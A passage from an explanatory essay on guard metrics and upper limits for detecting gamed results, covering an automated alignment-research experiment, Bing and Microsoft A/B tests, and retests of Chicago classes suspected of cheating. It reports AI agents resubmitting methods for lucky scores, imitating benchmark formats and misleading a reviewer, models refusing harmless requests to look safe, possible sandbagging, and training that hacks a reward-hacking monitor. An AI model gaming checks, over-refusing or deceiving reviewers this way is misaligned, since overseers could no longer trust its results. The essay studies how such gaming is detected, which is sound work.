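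The company should set the margin before it sees the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can decide the outcome. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a 5-point margin in advance for how much accuracy a model could lose when another model challenged its answers. The trained model passed, with an interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points for the change in accuracy. The original model failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5 points.

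Ideally, the margin reflects the smallest harm that matters, but the test may be too small to detect a difference of that size. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because its 2,000 test items are too few to detect a smaller difference, and it recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would do serious harm. Spotify advises teams new to guards to start with the first rule, which needs no margin, because these teams tend to set margins that block good features or miss real harm.

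If the company applies the first rule to ten independent guards at the 5% level, an honest result with no side effects has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Testing each guard at 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5% but makes real harm harder to detect.

Under the second rule, a change must pass every guard. Schultzberg and colleagues show that this rule does not need a stricter significance level, because a change that does unacceptable harm to any one guard still has at most a 5% chance of passing that guard. But it does reject more good changes. If each of ten independent guards has 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10). To keep 80% power for the whole decision, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% chance of rejecting a good change among the guards and the target metric. With ten guards, each test then needs about 98% power, which takes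 roughly 2.3 times as much data as 80% power does.

Spotify combines the two rules. It recommends releasing a change only if at least one target metric improves significantly, every guard passes the second rule, no metric falls significantly, and no integrity check fails.

### A worked case: automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment that used most of these safeguards together. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model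 for about 30 minutes with each method, and received scores from a separate evaluator.

The target metric combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 62% but the geometric mean is 34%. If the third does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gained little by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

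In a side experiment without this protection, a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. It also closed 69.4% on the benchmark that Chen and colleagues had reserved as the held-out test, so it would have passed if that had been the only check. A single held-out test can miss a narrow fix if it resembles the visible benchmark too closely.

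In the main experiment, each held-out benchmark measured the same behaviour as the visible ones but used new scenarios, another subject area or a different format. The evaluator kept the held-out benchmarks under a separate user account that the agents could not read. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the target metric. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

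Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge rates the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the three scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The top-ranked methods therefore did little or no better on the audit than the middle-ranked ones, as the weak form of Goodhart's law would predict. Chen and colleagues point out that small models may have little room left to improve, or that progress may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per behaviour.

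The main guard against side effects was a capability check, which tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 tasks that require following precise instructions (IFEval). A method failed the check only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay wholly below the untrained model's.

This is a lenient form of the first decision rule. The half-width of a 95% interval for a pass rate p on n questions is about:

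1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an untrained model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, its half-width is 6.0 points and its interval runs from 69.0% to 81.0%. If it answers only 125 correctly after training, the new interval runs from 55.8% to 69.2%. The intervals still overlap, so the model passes despite losing 12.5 points. It fails only if it answers 124 or fewer correctly. The threshold depends on the starting score and the number of questions, and Chen and colleagues put it at a loss of roughly 11 to 13 points.

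The check is weak partly because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Suppose a model falls from 150 to 130 correct answers out of 200 because it now misses 30 questions it used to get right and gets 10 right that it used to miss. The check passes this 10-point loss, but comparing the models question by question would have revealed it. If training had made no difference, the 40 changed answers should have split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 trials. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used paired comparisons on 500 to 700 questions and could rule out average changes of more than about 2 to 3 points in its own measure.

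The reported methods lost some ability to follow instructions. IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. All of these methods passed. If training had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is higher because the runs used the same 200 tasks and some shared an untrained model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that no single comparison could establish. Scores on the other two tests mostly did not fall much, though one method lost 10 points in mathematics.

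Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. They write "preserving general capability" in the abstract and "largely preserving" in the online version. The second wording fits the results better.

To detect cheating, an AI monitor read the code for every method before training and checked that it used no benchmark data and no answers from a stronger model. After each run, a transcript monitor rated how suspicious parts of the record were, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every flagged case in full. The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), including failed attempts.

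In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping noise would raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since Chen and colleagues do not know how much the monitor missed. They also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

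Some of the clearest evidence about large gains comes from another side experiment, in which agents optimised one jailbreak benchmark at a time. A model can look safer on such a benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind, so the guard metric was how often it still answered harmless ones. Methods that failed this guard closed 80.1% of the gap on the HarmBench benchmark and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for methods that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests. In this setting, a very high score was a good reason to suspect an exploit, and the guard showed that the exploit was refusing harmless requests.

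### Where the upper limit comes from

Some upper limits are true ceilings, such as the physical limit on a processor's speed. A task with no honest solution also has a true ceiling, which is zero, so any pass is evidence of a fault or an exploit.

Errors in the answer key also create a ceiling, but the company has to estimate how many there are. If it checks 100 questions from a large test and finds six with wrong answers, the error rate for the whole test could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. That puts the ceiling between 87% and 98%, so only a score above 98% would be strong evidence of a problem. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before admitting it, a sample so small that an error rate of up to 11% remains plausible even if all 25 are correct.

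Published results offer a less certain limit. In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents twelve research problems and measured two reference scores for each, one from a simple solution without expert knowledge and one from a published expert method. One problem is to recognise autism from brain scans made at different hospitals. Published methods score about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a score of 0.95 would be worth investigating. The model might, for example, have learned to recognise the hospital instead of autism.

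But scores can exceed the best published result. On seven of the twelve problems, at least one AI model's average score exceeded the expert reference, which Avanesyan and colleagues explicitly do not treat as an upper bound. A company that set its upper limit at the expert reference would have reviewed the leading result on most of these problems.

A company's own past results have a similar weakness, though they make the false positive rate easier to estimate. If honest results are random draws from a distribution that doesn't change, the chance that a new one beats all n earlier ones is 1 / (n + 1). With 12 past updates, a limit set at the previous best would flag one honest update in 13, and the company would need 99 past results to reduce that rate to one in 100. If the company tries k new versions and reports the best, the chance becomes k / (n + k), so the best of 20 honest versions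 would exceed the best of 12 past results more than 60% of the time. Both formulas fail when the technology is improving, because old results set the limit too low.

Forecasts can be used to set an upper limit that allows for expected progress. Before a test, people who know what has changed write down the range of scores they expect, and the top of that range becomes the limit. Someone who hopes to avoid a review might forecast too wide a range, so it helps to ask people outside the team and to record how often their forecasts turn out right. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI models to predict whether a research idea will work, mainly to avoid expensive experiments on ideas that won't. The same predictions could be used to set an upper limit.

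The best limit depends on how much a review costs compared with missing a gamed result. If missing one costs 20 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of gaming exceeds 5%. In the earlier example without breakthroughs, the chance reaches 5% at a gain of about 5.3 points. With the limit set there, the company would review about 39 gamed results and 45 honest ones out of every 1,000. The earlier limit of 8 points catches fewer gamed results but hardly any honest ones, so the lower limit is better only if reviews are cheap.

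### When a low score is the good result

For some tests, the acceptance band needs a lower limit to catch implausibly weak results. A developer may face restrictions if its model scores highly on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, so the developer benefits from a low score. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Chance provides one such limit. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses should get about 25% right. A score of 15% or lower would occur by luck less than once in 1,000 times, so it suggests that the model recognised correct answers and avoided them, or that the scorer misread its answers. A second limit could come from related but harmless tests. If the model does well on ordinary biology questions but scores close to chance on the dangerous ones, the developer should check whether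 it refused to answer or held back.

Chen and colleagues used an audit that rewarded low harm ratings in some of their runs, though they did not test dangerous abilities. They noticed that a model that produces nonsense would look harmless, because a judge would find nothing to object to, so they counted an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if the number of different words was less than 40% of the total. They rejected a model if it produced significantly more conversations made up entirely of degenerate answers than the untrained model did. They also rejected models that showed more signs of recognising the audit as a test, since a model might behave well only while being observed.

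For the same reason, they excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 5% or above 90%. A score near zero might mean that the model could not do the task at all, and a score above 90% would leave too little room for improvement.

### What a flag should trigger

The company should review a flagged result before publishing or relying on it. When a guard metric falls at Spotify, the team decides what to do, since a large benefit may justify a small harm. An unusually high score should also prompt a decision.

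*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter language model, describes a procedure for confirming reward hacking. Automatic checks first look for tampering and for unusually high rewards earned with little work. A reviewer then examines each full record in context, and every suspected case gets a second, independent review. The developers confirm reward hacking only if they can link a specific action to manipulating the evaluation, and they leave unclear cases for a person to decide. Most of the hacking they found apparently came from defects in the tasks and scoring, so a confirmed case is often a reason to repair the test as well as discard the score.

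The review should consider whether the guard itself is at fault. Beam's developers checked whether hidden tests relied on assumptions that the task did not support, and looked for inconsistent grades on nearly identical solutions. The company also needs to review a random sample of unflagged results to estimate how much its guards miss. If it examines 100 and finds no gaming, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged results are gamed.

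Automatic rejection makes sense when wrongly rejecting a result does little harm. Chen and colleagues' agents tried more than 150 methods for most behaviours, so losing a few good ones mattered little. Automatic rejection is also practical in training, where a model may produce thousands of solutions a day, far more than people can review. The Beam developers gave no reward to solutions that their judge model classified as successful hacks, but this approach also rewards the model being trained for getting hacks past the judge.

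### Guards that become targets

A guard becomes less useful once there is an incentive to move it. Repeated attempts can weaken it even without anyone trying to deceive. If a check wrongly passes a harmful version of the coding agent 5% of the time, and the company tests 14 equally harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is just over 50%. If the company then releases the highest-scoring version that passed, it is likely to release one whose harm the guard missed by chance.

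In two of Chen and colleagues' larger runs, the search stopped right at the limit of a guard. Teams of twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten behaviours at once, and the guard rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more than the untrained one. In the first run, the highest-scoring model closed 48.0% of the safety gap but failed the guard, while the best model to pass every check closed 21.6%. The interval for this winner's refusal rating started at 1.024, exactly the limit. In the second run, the winner passed by 0.001. Both winners probably refused slightly more than the untrained models, but by too little for the guard to reject them.

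The guard was still useful in these runs because it excluded the models that refused most. Training directly against a guard can damage it more. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies training in which a monitor checks for reward hacking. In certain setups, models stopped exploiting the loophole, but their rate of correct answers also fell to less than half the original. The paper counts this as a way of hacking the monitor. A company that tracked only the share of flagged runs would have seen an improvement.

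Regulators face the same problem when they publish a metric. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers an audit of how much harmful content a platform recommends. An automatic detector scores each post, and the platform passes if the average score is low enough. But the platform can choose among versions of the same post, such as ones with different captions or thumbnails, and show the one that scores lowest.

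In one of Burnat and Davidson's invented examples, a platform passes the audit if its recommendations have an average score of at most 0.20. The original harmful posts score at least 0.85, but a reworded version of one scores only 0.10, so a platform could recommend nothing except that version and still pass. Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version receives. Rewording then no longer lowers a post's score, and a platform that passes can devote at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of its recommendations to harmful posts. This guarantee depends on the auditor grouping the versions correctly, and it doesn't cover new kinds of rewording outside the published rules. The company with the coding agent could similarly run several equivalent sets of tests on each fix and count only the worst result.

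Keeping a guard metric secret also helps, but less so the more the metric is used. Chen and colleagues hid their held-out benchmarks from the agents, then used the scores to choose which leading methods to test further. From then on, they treated the held-out benchmarks as part of the selection process and relied on the Petri audit, which they had not used to choose those methods, as the final test.

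## Surprising results in online product experiments

Technology companies have used guard metrics and upper limits on their own products since at least 2012, and they probably have the longest record of investigating results that looked too good. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Booking.com each run more than 10,000 online experiments a year. Most of the detailed cases come from Microsoft, where Ron Kohavi led the experimentation team. Two of them involve jumps in revenue at the search engine Bing, one of which was real and the other the result of a fault.

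### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were worse.

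Bing's executives wanted to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug was a success by their measures. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company that judged experiments this way would make its search results worse on purpose. The gain in these measures counts as gaming even though nobody intended it.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

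queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each version, so that number cannot show an improvement. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall could mean that people found their answer sooner or gave up. Sessions per user should rise when search results improve, because satisfied people come back more often, so Bing made it a key part of how it judges experiments. Sessions per user also serves as a guard metric when a team is trying to raise revenue.

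Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in all. If a fault raises queries per session to 2.3 but cuts sessions to 9.6, the total rises to about 22. Queries per user are up 10%, while sessions per user are down 4%.

Kohavi and colleagues do not report what happened to sessions per user during the real fault, so the case shows why Bing chose this measure but does not test it. The measure is also hard to use in a short experiment. Running an experiment longer usually makes estimates more precise, but the precision for sessions per user barely improved over 31 days because the differences between users also grew. A team that wants to detect a small fall therefore needs more users from the start.

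### The headline that set off an alarm

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by joining each one to the first line of text below it. The idea had a low priority and waited more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, the new headlines brought in enough money to trigger an automatic alarm for unusually high revenue. According to the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, such alarms usually indicate a serious bug, such as recording each payment twice or showing only advertisements on the page.

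This time the 12% rise in revenue was real. It was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and it came without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Kohavi and Thomke give the same figures, but the two accounts are not independent because Kohavi co-wrote both.

The false gain was more than twice as large as the real one, so the size of the gain could not have distinguished this case from the earlier one. Repeating the experiment could rule out luck but not a fault, so the steady measures of user experience were more useful evidence. A small harm was still possible, because a noisy measure such as sessions per user can fall slightly without the change being statistically significant.

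Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a simple change produces a gain this large only once every few years. Suppose that means one experiment in 30,000, and that one in 1,000 has a fault serious enough to set off the alarm. Then 30 of every 31 alarms come from faults. An engineer who assumed that every alarm was a bug would nearly always be right, but would have rejected the best revenue idea in Bing's history.

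Microsoft later built the two-sided threshold into its software. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) report in *A Dirty Dozen* that the software sends alerts and automatically shuts down experiments when a metric makes a large unexpected move in either direction. This limits the harm to users, but someone still has to find out why the metric moved before discarding the idea being tested.

An alarm that works from the first hours of an experiment needs limits that start wide and narrow as data accumulate. Kohavi and colleagues consider a change that has no effect. After 21 days, 95% of estimates would fall within a certain range around zero, but an estimate from the first day alone has a 67% chance of falling outside that range. Using the 21-day range from the start would therefore flag many results that are only noise.

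### What caused other surprising gains

An experiment on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, replaced a link to the Outlook.com email site with a button that opened the mail program on the user's computer. Dmitriev and colleagues report that clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. But measures of satisfaction and of how many users returned did not change significantly, and the extra clicks on the mail button declined quickly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the old website, and may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

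In the Windows Store, views of one type of page unexpectedly rose by 10%. The new version had left those pages blank, so users kept trying to open them.

Other gains were only errors in recording clicks. A browser usually reports a click by sending a short message to the company's server, but many browsers cancel the message if the user moves to a new page too soon. If a browser loses half of these messages and a new design cuts the loss to 40%, the recorded clicks rise by 20% even though nobody clicks more. The 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues describes several experiments in which a small added delay made a design look better in this way. Internet Explorer sent its messages even after the user had left, so its recorded clicks in effect served as a guard metric, and a gain that appeared only in other browsers was a sign of this error.

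A single change can produce both real and false gains. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on the MSN home page open in a new tab, recorded clicks on the link rose, but in most browsers more than half of the rise came from a recording error. Kohavi and Thomke nevertheless present the change as a success. Among about 900,000 British users, those who opened Hotmail clicked 8.9% more on the home page, and a later test on 2.7 million Americans gave similar results. Kohavi and colleagues also report a positive long-term effect.

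In 2013 Bing tested slightly different text colours, and users appeared to find what they wanted more often and faster. Its designers were sceptical because the colours were barely distinguishable. Bing repeated the experiment on 32 million users and saw the gain again. *A dirty dozen*, a blog summary of Dmitriev and colleagues' paper, notes that Bing repeats an experiment whenever a key metric improves.

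An experiment repeated to check a surprising result should use newly assigned users. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which metrics unrelated to the change moved. Many of these effects disappeared when they repeated the experiment on a larger sample. They traced such results to earlier experiments on the same groups of users, whose behaviour had not yet returned to normal. One group that had a very bad experience because of a bug had still not fully recovered three months later.

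### Checking the split of users

A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and actual split of users that is too large to be due to chance. For example, an experiment should send half its users to each version, but the analysis contains far more users from one version. Testing for a mismatch checks the experiment's integrity, because a mismatch means something went wrong in the assignment, recording or analysis.

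The usual method is a chi-square test, the kind Fisher used on Mendel's peas. For a planned split of 50:50 with a users in one version and b in the other, the statistic is:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that every experiment must pass a test for sample ratio mismatch before the team sees its results. An experiment fails if a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 experiments, which corresponds to a test statistic above about 12.1.

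Microsoft describes an MSN team that increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. The team expected users to engage more, but engagement appeared to fall. The experiment failed the mismatch test, and an investigation found that some users had clicked so much that the software misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team corrected this, the results showed an increase in engagement.

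Suppose each version has 100,000 users, of whom 95,000 click twice and 5,000 click 20 times, for an average of 2.9 clicks. The new version makes everyone click 5% more, but the bot filter removes 3,000 of its heaviest users. The remaining 97,000 average 2.49 clicks, so the 5% gain looks like a 14% loss. The mismatch statistic is 3,000² / 197,000, or 45.7, far above the limit.

The test depends heavily on the number of users. With a tenth as many users in each group, the averages would be just as misleading, but the statistic would be only 4.6 and the experiment would pass.

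Microsoft reports that about 6% of its experiments have a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for experiments that analyse only users who meet some condition, such as visiting the checkout page. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page about the problem, lists no other companies known to have published figures. At Microsoft's rate, about 600 of 10,000 experiments would fail, while chance alone would cause about five failures if the 6% is based on the company's usual limit. A failed test therefore almost always indicates a real fault, although it does not identify the fault or show whether the experiment's result is too high or too low.

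An even split of visitors is not enough to make a result believable. Kohavi reviewed a published test in which new wording on a button apparently raised clicks by 75%. In that test, 22,208 visitors saw the old wording and 22,129 saw the new one, so the mismatch statistic is only 0.14 and the test passes easily. Kohavi doubted the result anyway, partly because the company, Optimizely, was still showing the old wording on its own website, which is odd if it believed the new one was so much better. The test report also suggested that the team had tested several pages, in which case one of them could have produced a large gain by luck.

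Kohavi also objected that the published report judged its sample size using a power calculation that assumed the true gain was the measured 75%. This is circular, because any statistically significant result will appear to have at least 50% power when the power is calculated from its own estimated gain. He assumed a gain of 5% instead, which would have required about 688,000 visitors for each version.

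### How often guard metrics stop a launch

InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), citing the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, reports that guard metrics flag about 25 experiments a month at Airbnb, and that the company eventually stops about five of them. The system is meant to catch changes that help one team's metrics while harming another's. It flags a change if a guard metric falls by more than a chosen limit, and for sensitive metrics such as revenue it can flag any statistically significant fall. It also requires enough data to keep the standard error below a set fraction of the limit, such as 0.8.

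That fraction allows a fair number of false alarms. If the standard error is exactly 0.8 times the limit, a change with no effect has about an 11% chance of crossing the limit by luck, and a change whose true harm equals the limit has only a 50% chance of being caught. So some of the 20 flagged experiments that Airbnb allows to continue each month are probably harmless. In others, the company may have accepted a real loss in return for a larger benefit.

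Spotify's 42% rollback rate is harder to interpret because it includes experiments that only failed to improve their target metric. But Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* attributes all the rollbacks to preventing harm to secondary metrics, and Rydberg's (2026) *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* gives both explanations.

Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two departments that run about 80% of the company's experiments, about 12% of experiments improve a target metric without harming anything else. About 64% produce what Spotify calls learning, a valid result clear enough to support a decision. The difference of 52 percentage points consists of experiments in which some metric got worse and experiments that were large enough to find an effect but found none. None of these percentages isolates the cases most relevant to gaming, in which the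 target metric rose while a guard metric fell.

When a change improves one metric but harms another, the team can sometimes keep the gain and remove the harm. Bing (2013) reported an experiment that added extra links to advertisements. The links raised revenue but worsened measures of user experience, probably because they took up space. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search. The revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable effect on users.

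A falling guard metric can also be misleading. When an MSN team moved a group of links higher up the home page, the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%. This happened because views rose by 200% while clicks rose by only 74%. Revenue also went up. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two counts used to calculate any ratio.

Spotify has also considered how its teams might game the 64% learning rate. A test needs only about a quarter as much data to detect an effect twice as large, so a team could make an inconclusive experiment look informative by declaring that it was looking only for large effects. Spotify proposes three guard metrics, which are the precision of the estimates, the number of completed experiments and the share that find an improvement.

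### Accidents and selective reporting

Most of the false gains in these accounts came from bugs, confused users, recording errors or luck. Only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing produce positive results, according to Kohavi and Thomke, and a low success rate raises the risk that a positive result is due to luck. The accounts include little deliberate gaming, even though Kohavi and colleagues say that many Bing projects had incentives to raise query share and revenue.

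The record is therefore better evidence about detecting accidents than about detecting someone who wants to avoid being caught. A bug that worsens search results isn't designed to escape detection, but a team that wanted to raise revenue at users' expense could look up which metrics Bing monitors and choose a kind of harm that those metrics register slowly or not at all.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Kohavi and colleagues picked puzzling, instructive examples that each took weeks or months to explain, so gains with more ordinary causes are probably missing. Spotify sells its experimentation software, and Rydberg's article on the 42% figure invites readers to start a free trial. The most useful number would be the share of alarms for implausibly good results that turned out to be real. The closest substitute is Kohavi's recollection that about nine in ten of the extreme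 results he questioned were invalid, but that estimate includes faults of every kind.

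## Retests of school classes with unusual score gains

School tests allow a more direct check on large gains than most product experiments do, because the same students can take another test under supervision. In 2002 the Chicago public schools retested 117 classes, including some that had made very large gains but showed no other sign of cheating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt helped choose the classes, using their method for detecting teachers or administrators who changed or supplied students' answers.

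### Two signs of cheating

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), analysed how Chicago students in grades three to seven answered each question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000. Each year's test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. From 1996, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back students in certain grades who scored too low.

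One sign of cheating is a large gain that vanishes. If a teacher changes answers, the students score higher without learning more, so they should gain unusually little the next year, unless their new teachers cheat too. The students of an excellent teacher should keep at least part of their gain. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes from 0 to 1 by their average gain and calculated:

vanishing gain = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

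A class whose gain is at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th the next scores 1.71, while one whose gain drops only to the 60th scores 1.06. The following year's gain is in effect a guard metric for this year's.

The other sign is an improbable pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each student's background and scores in other years to predict how likely the student was to choose each answer. They then ranked every class on four measures:

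- the least likely block of identical answers that students gave to consecutive questions
- the similarity of students' answers across the whole test
- the variation in that similarity between questions, since a teacher might change the answers to only some of them
- the tendency to get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other students who had the same total score

The last measure uses the squared gap between a student's result on a question (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of students with the same total score who got it right. A correct answer adds 0.81 if only 10% of those students got the question right, but 0.01 if 90% did. Jacob and Levitt squared a class's ranks on the four measures and added them to get its overall score for suspicious answers.

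Some honest classes will rank high for both suspicious answers and vanishing gains by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many more did so than chance would explain. Of every 1,000 results, 50 are in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If the two signs were unrelated in honest classes, two or three of those 50 would also be in the top 5% for vanishing gains. In Chicago about 13 were, which is ten or eleven more than expected, or about 1% of all results. Jacob and Levitt's actual calculation also adjusts for a slight relationship between the signs, which they measured among classes with unremarkable answers.

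They estimated that cheating affected 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any given section and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four sections, depending on the cut-offs. Their overall estimate is 4% to 5% of classes a year.

These estimates assume that the two signs would still be only weakly related among the most suspicious classes if nobody cheated. Jacob and Levitt found no cheating when they randomly assigned students to imaginary classes, so the formulas alone do not create the pattern. But students in an imaginary class don't share a teacher, so the test could not rule out an honest style of teaching that produces both signs. Jacob and Levitt checked one such possibility, that a teacher had spent months on a topic such as fractions. In suspected classes, the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely to test the same skill than in other classes.

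Suspected cheating also fit the incentives to cheat. It rose in low-achieving classes after the district raised the stakes, but not in average or better ones. It was about 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to handle two different tests.

The method misses a lot of moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it flagged the class only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged the class just over 50% of the time. When they instead simulated an excellent teacher who produced an equally large gain, it flagged only 2% of classes. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of this kind of cheating, relative to excellent teaching, by more than 25.

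### The 2002 retest

Jacob and Levitt (2002) tested the method on new results in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Chicago already retested about 100 classes a year and had recently concentrated on those with the largest gains. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. Even so, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action.

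Jacob and Levitt selected classes using only the current gain and the pattern of answers, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. Suspected classes were generally in the top few percent for suspicious answers on at least one section of the test. Jacob and Levitt also included classes with large gains but ordinary answers, classes drawn at random from the rest, and four that anonymous callers had accused of cheating. District staff made the final choice from this list and limited the number of classes at any one school because some principals objected.

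The table shows the average gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test, followed by the change from that test to the retest. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading: gain, then change on retest | Mathematics: gain, then change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8, then −16.2 | 30.0, then −10.7 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6, then −8.8 | 17.3, then −10.5 |
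| Anonymous accusation | 4 | 26.2, then −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6, then +0.5 | 28.8, then −3.3 |
| Random selection (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5, then −2.3 | 14.5, then −2.3 |

The random classes show roughly how far scores fall for innocent reasons, such as students trying less hard because the retest did not count. Suspected classes lost several times as much. In reading, none of the 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost more than seven points, while over 80% of the classes with both large gains and unusual answers did. If the district had treated a loss of more than seven points as a failure, it would have had no false positives among those 17, but with so few classes, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%.

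Jacob and Levitt were evaluating their own method, but they chose the groups and predicted the results before the retest, which makes the evidence much stronger than if they had explained the results afterward. Some of their measures also worked better than others. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more on the retest than other classes. Identical blocks of answers, the most obvious sign to a human reader, predicted an extra loss of only about three points, a barely significant result.

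In 29 classes, scores fell by more than a year's progress on average, and district staff investigated these classes further by checking erasures and visiting schools. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. A failed retest is good evidence that the original score was inflated, but it doesn't show who inflated it.

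### What a large gain showed on its own

In mathematics, classes with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points and those with ordinary answers 28.8, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their gains alone. But the suspicious classes lost 10.7 points on the retest, compared with 3.3 for the others. The reading results are less clear evidence because the suspicious classes had gained more than the others before the retest.

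Jacob and Levitt also found that each extra point of original gain predicted a further loss of roughly 0.2 points across all the retested classes. This relationship almost disappeared among the classes they had not suspected. This suggests that a large gain alone was not a warning sign when the answers looked ordinary, though that comparison included only 41 classes.

The retest does not show how many of Chicago's large gains came from cheating, because Jacob and Levitt did not retest a random sample of them. Their earlier estimates suggest that, among the 5% of results with the most extreme gains that vanished the following year, roughly a fifth to just over a third came from cheating. The true share could be higher, since some cheating leaves no trace in the answers. The share among all large gains, including those that lasted, is probably lower.

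An upper limit on gains, or even an acceptance band, would also have missed the 21 classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains, because the false scores had brought them up to about the city average. On the retest, their gains since 2001 fell to about 7 or 8 points, half a normal year's progress. Jacob and Levitt think these teachers had taught their students little and cheated to hide it.

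Passing a retest does not prove that the teacher was good. A class may have made a large gain because its score the year before was artificially low, perhaps because of a bad teacher or a disrupted test. The retest confirms what the students can do now, but cannot show whether the earlier score was accurate. It also does not detect coaching for the particular test. Students who have practised the style of question on the Iowa test will probably do well on another version of it, much as an AI model tuned to a benchmark's format might do well on new questions in the same format.

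### Audit tests

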